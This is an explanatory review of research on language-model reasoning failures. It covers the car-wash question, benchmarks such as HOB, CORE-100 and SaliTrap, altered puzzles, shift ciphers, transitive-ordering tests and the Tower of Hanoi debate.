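These experiments mostly examine a single next word, but a reasoning model writes thousands. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in chains of thought. In one case, deleting the word "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". Their original probabilities were close, at 14.4 and 12.1 percent, so a small disturbance was enough. When the researchers asked the model whether deleting "and" would make a difference, it said no.

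They then used such answers to improve the models' reasoning. For each question, they looked at the prompt words the model had judged unimportant, found the most influential one, removed most of its direct influence and had the model answer again. This raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points on maths problems, though larger models gained less.

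## Why do models miss requirements that a question leaves unstated?

Models can also make mistakes when a question contains no irrelevant information. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

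Unlike the size of the kiwis, the distance is relevant to the choice between walking and driving, since walking 50 metres usually makes sense. But the car has to be at the car wash, and this unstated requirement overrides the distance.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question, and 42 wrongly chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times. Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

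Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, while the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

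### How much the distance matters

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models preferred one answer to the other. They calculated a score from the probabilities of the two words:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. A score of 2.3 makes "walk" about ten times as likely as "drive".

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. The coffee-shop score should start positive and become negative as the distance grows. If the need to have the car there determined the models' answers, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, and the researchers expected it to be flat.

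None of the models had a flat car-wash curve. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for coffee, but from a lower starting point. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average difference, all distances | First distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
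| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The requirement therefore did affect the models, but a short distance outweighed it in most of them. Qwen3-32B still preferred walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance, which Li and colleagues attribute to its weak preference for walking, even when the trip is to get coffee.

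They describe the effect of the requirement as a roughly constant shift, but for Qwen3-8B the difference was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average. A sloping curve also doesn't prove that a model overlooks the requirement. A solver that knows the car has to be there could still be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres, because the longer distance is a second reason to drive.

The models also had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six wordings of the question here but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, which used a different format.

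### Which requirements models miss

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark) and gave it to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement overrides an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price. The requirements are of five types:

| Type | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
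| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unsafe to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy on it ranged from 29.4 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 60.6 percent. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy was 70.0 percent with a strong cue and 84.3 percent with a weak one.

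Li and colleagues don't explain why presence is so hard. One possible reason is that the question mentions no obstacle. A sofa is obviously heavy and a flat tyre is obviously a problem, but the car's only problem is its location. Jo connects the car-wash question with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is how a system can work out which facts stay the same when someone acts. In the car-wash question, the unstated fact is that the car stays in the driveway when the owner walks away.

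### Pairs that differ by one fact

A model that answers "drive" may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may favour driving for any errand. Asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish between these explanations, because that errand doesn't require the car. HOB includes rewritten questions of this kind, but most of them differ from the originals in several ways.

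Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a test of 100 scenarios, each with two versions. In the active version, an unstated requirement applies. In the removed version, a small edit eliminates it. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, removes the need for a way to move something heavy. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed their choice.

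The score is called selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that same option when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0 whichever option it prefers.

Suppose a question asks whether to walk or drive to collect a couch from a nearby shop, and its partner asks the same about a lamp. Two imaginary models answer each version seven times:

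| Model | Drives for the couch | Drives for the lamp | Accuracy on the couch | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Mostly selective | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 86% | 6/7 − 1/7 = 0.71 |

The cautious model would rank first on a test that asked only about the couch, although it gives the same answer regardless of the object. Accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, which is 50 percent for the cautious model and 86 percent for the selective one.

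In general, the usual accuracy score exceeds the paired one by half the difference between two error rates:

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

A model can apply a requirement that is absent, at rate p_R, or miss one that is present, at rate 1 − p_A. All ten models in the main test made the first error more often, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they did. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 91.6 percent on the active versions, where the requirement is present, but 80.5 percent when the versions without it were also counted.

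| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
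| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but came fourth for selectivity, because it also applied requirements that weren't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the human raters. The human score is inflated, though, because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so the raters' selectivity could not fall below 0.6 on any pair.

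Selectivity also gives both errors equal weight, although driving to collect a lamp only wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash makes it impossible to wash the car. A model with a cautious habit may therefore be more useful to someone seeking advice than its selectivity suggests, even though the habit isn't evidence of reasoning about the requirement.

The car-wash type of error was still common in July 2026, when Li and colleagues ran this test. On average, models chose driving only 46 percent of the time when asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Some models may have seen discussions of the viral question by then, but that is less likely to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answers the original correctly, since it already did so in February, days after the question appeared.

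### Do better prompts help?

When Jo made Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation, task, action and result in order, its right answers rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. When Jo instead gave it the facts, including that the car was in the driveway, it answered correctly only six times.

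The order in which a model writes its analysis and its answer seems to matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the same four steps led the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer 100 times out of 100. When the steps were inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one case the model recommended walking, then wrote an analysis that correctly identified the need for the car, too late to affect the answer.

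Both of Jo's studies used a single question whose answer was always "drive", so neither could show whether a prompt merely made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tested for this with CORE-100, trying three prompts on four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by just 0.04.

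Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then became 31 percentage points more likely to apply a requirement that was absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy barely changed on the versions where the requirement was active, so an ordinary test would not have detected the harm.

Paired scoring may not fully explain why the improvements disappeared. On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. The model improved by more than ten points both where a requirement applied and where the rewrite had removed it, and a general shift towards caution would not account for both gains. But on CORE-100, which used different questions and made the model choose between two options, the same prompt slightly lowered its selectivity.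 Li and colleagues could not say which of these differences mattered.

Stating the requirement was more effective. When the researchers added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, accuracy on the active versions rose from 80 to 97 percent for Llama 4 Scout and from 87 to 98 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a clause about the colour of the couch's cover made almost no difference. So these models could usually act on the requirement once it was in the text.

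Automatic grading can introduce the same bias towards caution. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and gave it the requirement that a scenario tested, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. Without that information, it graded all 96 correctly.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute such failures to salience bias, a tendency to work with the prominent details of a request and overlook what the task depends on. Their test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but can't be carried out. One type involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests include numbers that encourage calculation.

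Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognising the problem and declining to plan around it in 54.8 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. Models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and selected ones that a strong model had failed.

Sometimes a model mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86 percent of the cases in which it showed awareness of the trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognised the problem and refused outright. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem and went ahead in 44.0 percent of all cases and avoided the trap in 27.1 percent, so it went ahead in about 62 percent of the cases in which it recognised the problem.

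The researchers then took cases of this kind from four models and asked the models about the physical facts without the original task. More than 90 percent of the new answers were right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. The evidence is convincing for these cases, in which the models had already mentioned the problem. The evidence is weaker for the many cases in which a model never mentioned it, which made up 60 percent of Doubao-Seed-2.0's answers.

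Prompts that told two models to check whether a task was possible greatly improved their scores on SaliTrap. But SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so a model that objected to every request would also score well. Testing the models on possible tasks with similar wording and numbers would show whether the prompts improved their judgement or only made them object more often.

### Famous puzzles made easy

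Models make a different kind of oversight on altered puzzles, where the text contains everything the solver needs. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. If each purple one meets a different yellow one, all the chameleons end up maroon.

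Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4 to 17.5 percent, while the reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. To check whether the models could solve such easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of them to new settings. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. These are the percentages of correct answers for those 64:

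| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models did better in the new setting, so resemblance to the famous puzzle was part of the problem. It can't have been the whole problem, since GPT-4o still failed almost half of the questions that were meant to be obvious, even though they described unfamiliar situations. In this smaller set, o3 did about as well on the easy versions as on the originals.

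The written solutions are more direct evidence of memory. In 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors in eleven models, using 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often giving a remembered solution that no longer fitted.

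The first answers to the car-wash question are less likely to have come from a remembered solution, because the question had no famous original. Models seem instead to have used a shortcut that associates short distances with walking. Both kinds of error fit the general description of pattern matching, but changing a puzzle's setting should help only when the error comes from a remembered solution. A reworded car-wash question would still include the 50-metre distance, which could prompt the same shortcut.

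### People make similar mistakes

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the car-wash question, and 71.5 percent chose driving. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs, so he described it as about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure reflects differences between people who each answered once, while GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question. A person who has realised that the car must be at the car wash would probably say "drive" every time.

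In Fascendini and colleagues' riddle study, the 100 human participants solved 50.5 percent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones, which had no trick. The models did much better on the genuine riddles than on the altered ones. Looking for a trick that wasn't there accounted for 90.8 percent of the models' errors on the altered riddles, while taking the riddle literally accounted for 57.6 percent of people's errors on the genuine ones.

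This is good evidence that the models were not solving riddles as these people did. But the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the participants had no remembered solution to misapply. A closer comparison would be to give the altered versions to people who know the originals well. Some of them might answer too quickly and say that the cowboy's horse is called Monday.

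Other human errors resemble the models' more closely. When French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, many added the numbers. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even when they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

These mistakes may have different causes. The children may have learned that every school problem has an answer and that they can find it by using the numbers given, in which case telling them that some problems have no answer could help. That expectation doesn't explain the Moses illusion, in which people miss the substitution apparently because Moses is similar enough to Noah. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither does a model's pointless calculation in SaliTrap.

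Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models reason more accurately when the logically correct answer is also believable. This makes it hard to argue that sensitivity to content proves models don't reason without saying the same about people. The similarity doesn't establish that people and models use the same process, since a model trained on human writing could pick up human errors from the text.

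Comparing how people's and models' answers change with distance is more informative than comparing their answers at a single distance. If people's choice between walking and driving to the car wash also shifted gradually with distance, they might be weighing the distance against the need for the car, as most of the open models seemed to do. If those who chose driving did so at every distance, their answer would depend on the need for the car and not on the distance. Wunderlich asked people about only one distance, so his results can't distinguish these possibilities.

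## Do models apply a rule wherever it holds?

A person who has learned a rule can apply it to larger problems, new wording and unfamiliar material. A child who can arrange three friends by height can arrange thirty, and can do so whether a clue reads "Ann is taller than Ben" or "Ben is shorter than Ann".

A language model that fails after such a change may still have the rule. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply may still drop a digit when tired, and a model might make similar errors.

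The pattern of a model's mistakes can help show whether it slipped in applying a rule or lacks the rule. Random slips should become gradually more common as a task gets longer, and many should disappear when the model tries the same question again. If the mistakes depend on something irrelevant to the rule, such as how ordinary the right answer sounds, the model must be using something besides the rule.

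### Ciphers with unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who can count backwards through the alphabet can decode any message written in it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including this one. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

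GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the cipher shifted each letter by 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

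McCoy and colleagues predicted these effects before they ran the tests. They reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text would still tend to produce likely text when the task called for something else. The effects fit Kambhampati's approximate retrieval better than they fit stored answers, since GPT-4 could be biased towards a message that wasn't in its training data.

An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows both influences in one answer. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". The model explained the method correctly and then answered "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second word letter by letter but replaced the first with an English word that has the same opening letters.

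Training a model to reason reduced the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. The lower figure probably better reflects how well it applied the rule, because a solver can guess part of a likely message after decoding a few letters.

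On most rare versions of common tasks, o1-preview did far better than earlier models and about as well as on the common versions. On harder versions of the tasks, it again did better on the common variants. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It could also need more tokens for a rare variant even when it was about as accurate. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but used far more tokens for the second letter.

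These results are from 2024, and o1-preview was an early reasoning model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. They do show that one version of a task can be harder for a model than another, even when the model scores close to 100 percent on both.

### Who is standing in front?

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test around a very simple rule. If Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl. The test describes a line of people by comparing each person with the next, shuffles the comparisons and asks about the two people at the ends. A line of four might look like this:

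> Carl is in front of Dan. Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Carl. Is Amy in front of Dan?

A second wording describes the same line but states some of the comparisons in reverse, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". It also shuffles the comparisons again, but the answer is still yes.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. It was almost perfect on short lines. With 1,024 people, it got 77.5 percent right in the first wording, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent for the first wording and 25 percent for pairs.

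A model that had learned the rule but made random mistakes could produce a similar gap between those two scores. GPT-4.1 scored 68.5 percent on the second wording. If its mistakes on the two wordings were unrelated, it would get both right in about 53 percent of pairs (0.775 × 0.685), which is close to the actual figure.

In a separate check across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time when the researchers repeated an identical question, but 87.9 percent of the time when they sent the second wording. Random slips can't explain this gap, so some of its answers depended on the wording. Most of the drop came from turning the comparisons round. Agreement was 80.2 percent when the researchers reworded every comparison this way but kept the order, and 92.6 percent when they only shuffled the comparisons.

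The choice of words mattered even more. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the first wording dropped from 93.1 to 70.9 percent. It answered "yes" to 78 percent of these questions, although "yes" was right for only half of them. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent. The rule was the same in both cases, so these differences must come from the words.

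With invented words, Qwen3.5-27B scored about 87 percent when some people were "more zorbic than" others, but only 54.6 percent on the second wording when some were "vorpward" of others, even though the prompt explained that "morpward" meant the opposite. This is possibly because "more" and "less" work as opposites with almost any adjective, so the model could reuse a familiar pattern. For "vorpward" and "morpward", it had to use a rule given only in the prompt.

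### A shortcut through the line

The questions are easier than they seem, because they always concern the two ends of the line. Amy appears in only one comparison, and she is in front in it, so she must be at the front of the whole line. A model can work this out without tracing the people in between, as Jiang and Zhai themselves point out. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model has followed a long chain. The model may also answer wrongly because it failed to find a single sentence among a thousand.

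The paper's sample question accidentally illustrates the problem. One of its comparisons points the wrong way, which leaves the order of the two people undetermined, but a solver using the shortcut would still reach the intended answer. The error is probably a misprint, because GPT-4.1 scored 84 percent on fully reworded questions. If the test had regularly reversed comparisons like this, rewording all of them would have reversed the right answers.

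An earlier version of the test had a worse shortcut, because it listed everyone's names in the order they were standing. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions of this kind, and it scored at least 99 percent at every length up to 2,048 people. After they shuffled the names, its scores fell to 62 and 66 percent on the two wordings. A reader who saw only the first scores would have concluded that the model had learned a rule that worked at any length.

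### What reasoning adds

Jiang and Zhai also gave the test to GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reasoning effort | First wording, up to 1,024 people | Second wording, up to 1,024 people | First wording, 2,048 people | Second wording, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
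| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on both wordings with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94 percent on the first wording and 65 percent on the second. None of the answers were cut off, so it had not run out of space.

The drop to 65 percent with the second wording does not establish that the rule stopped working somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 people, because the placement of the reworded comparisons changed along with the length. They all came from the back of the line in the shorter lines but were scattered throughout the longest ones. Scattering them in shorter lines also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning, from 82.6 to 74.9 percent. The drop to 65 percent may therefore be due as much to the mixture of "in front of" and "behind" as to the length. The first wording had no such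 mixture, so it gives a fairer idea of the effect of length, and accuracy there fell by only about six points.

At low effort, with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both wordings 82.5 percent of the time, more often than at any other effort level. That answer was often wrong, though, and consistency is evidence of a rule only if the answers are also right.

Some training results suggest that a model can have an ability and fail to use it. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to almost every question about who was in front, even in short lines. Yet Jiang and Zhai could use a simple classifier to read the right answer from its internal activity. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on other relations, such as age and wealth. Its accuracy on the first wording of the "in front of" questions rose from 55.6 to 81.2 percent, although only 28 of the 600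 training steps changed the network.

With so few changes, the model seems more likely to have learned to use something it already had than to have learned a new rule. In Chomsky's terms, this would be an improvement in performance. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, brought the model to 100 percent on the relations it practised but left it at about 56 percent on "in front of". Even the model trained by reinforcement learning was unreliable on long lines. With 256 or more people, its answers to the two wordings agreed no more often than chance would predict.

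### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about rules and length began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. The Apple team included some of the researchers behind the kiwi problem. They used puzzles partly because models might have been trained on the answers to standard maths tests.

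One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and eight need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent was there.

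The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the larger ones. Near the point where they began to fail, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their token limit.

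Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. This made almost no difference on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, being given it should have helped. They seem instead to have had trouble carrying out the steps, which would make this a failure of performance more than of competence.

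But the failures were too sudden to be an accumulation of random slips. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Claude's accuracy was below 80 percent with seven disks and close to zero with eight. If Claude made independent mistakes at a steady rate, 80 percent accuracy over the 127 moves for seven disks would fall only to about 64 percent over the 255 moves for eight. Random word choice wasn't the cause either, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the researchers turned the randomness off.

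A steady rate of slips also makes it hard to explain where the first mistake occurs. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs of people across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of the larger river puzzles. That would resemble the effect of rare ciphers, but the river puzzle is also harder despite taking fewer moves, because it requires a search among many possible crossings, while a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

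### Objections to the puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test's design caused the collapse. Lawsen ran the experiments, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. According to The Decoder, he later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Some of its arguments are still worth considering.

The most damaging criticism concerns the river puzzle. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models got zero for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper. They replied that their main finding still held because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

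Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. By his own estimate of about ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Solutions exceed that limit only at around 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but most of the models had failed well before that.

He then suggested that models stop before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain an unfinished list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after only about 40 moves. A model that was keeping its answer short might have skipped the careful working and made mistakes in the list, which would fit the drop in the amount of reasoning. The published results don't show whether this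 happened.

Lawsen's last argument was that the models could solve the puzzle if allowed to answer in another form. He asked several of them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. But he ran only a few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Showing that models can find a general rule and express it as a program would require a puzzle whose solution isn't in textbooks.

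Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long series of steps by itself, so programs are irrelevant to their question. For someone who only needs the puzzle solved, a correct program is the better answer, and few people would write out 32,767 moves by hand. The two sides disagreed partly about what a model should have to do to show that it has the rule.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the AI critic Gary Marcus saw the collapse as the latest example of an old weakness of neural networks, which struggle with cases unlike their training data. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the findings were "wrong" and resulted from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

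Bubeck works for the company that makes those models, and the interview includes no scores to support his statement. His statement is still plausible, because a training quirk that made models cut their reasoning short would explain both the sudden collapse and the falling number of tokens. Developers could fix such a quirk without changing anything else about how the models work. Jiang and Zhai's results can't show whether he is right, since GPT-5.4 came before the models he was describing. The results do show that more reasoning can extend the range in which a model applies a rule almost perfectly.

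Kambhampati accepts that newer models have extended this range, which he calls the inference horizon, but he doubts that most of them have learned the underlying procedures. He thinks it more likely that they have learned from a growing number of examples and well-designed rewards. The two explanations predict different scores only on tests beyond the horizon, which become harder to build with each new generation of models.

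### Small models outside their training data

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a model from scratch, so that they know exactly what is in its training data. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a group at Arizona State University trained small networks to transform strings of letters step by step, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet. They then changed the task, the length of the strings or the format of the prompt. The networks did well on cases like those in their training data and much worse on others, sometimes writing fluent steps that led to the wrong answer. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought only looks like reasoning, and that it fails on cases unlike those in the training data.

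This agrees with the coverage experiments, in which small networks also failed on combinations that their training data did not support. But the study's networks were tiny and trained only on these transformations, while a large model is trained on many kinds of step in many settings and may have learned to reuse them. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including the critics, accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones. The study is therefore weaker evidence about what current models can't do than about what step-by-step training can fail to teach.

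### Finding the rule in a story

The cipher, line-of-people and Tower of Hanoi questions all specify which rule to use. Outside a test, people often have to recognise that a rule applies before they can use it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Abstract to Contextual*. Their test, ContextMATH, consists of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and another standard test, rewritten as stories.

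The first kind of rewrite keeps all the information but gives it a setting. Three unknown numbers might become the outputs of three parts of an energy system. The second kind, made only from the AIME problems, also hides some of the numbers. It might say that a panel's lights can form exactly 300 different pairs, where the plain version would say that there are 25 lights. These are some of the results for the 2025 competition, as percentages of correct answers:

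| Model | Original problem | Story | Story with hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.3 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so GPT-5's ten-point drop in the second column comes from three of them. But the pattern was much the same across the 61 models Cao and colleagues tested, and two more sets of stories for the 2024 problems gave similar results.

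Most of the errors came from setting up the wrong problem. When Cao and colleagues checked whether models could recover the underlying mathematics from a story, GPT-5 succeeded 81.4 percent of the time on average, and models recovered it less often when the original problem was harder. When GPT-5 had set up the right problem, it reached the solution 82.7 percent of the time, so calculation caused some of the errors too.

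Some of the difficulty may lie in the stories. In one original problem, three numbers can be anything up to and including 729. In the version with hidden numbers, three drones take steps that "must remain below a certain threshold". The clues identify the threshold as 729, but "below" excludes 729, which changes the answer. A model that took "below" literally would therefore get the problem wrong. Three experts reviewed the stories, so such cases may be rare, but even a few would matter in a set of 30.

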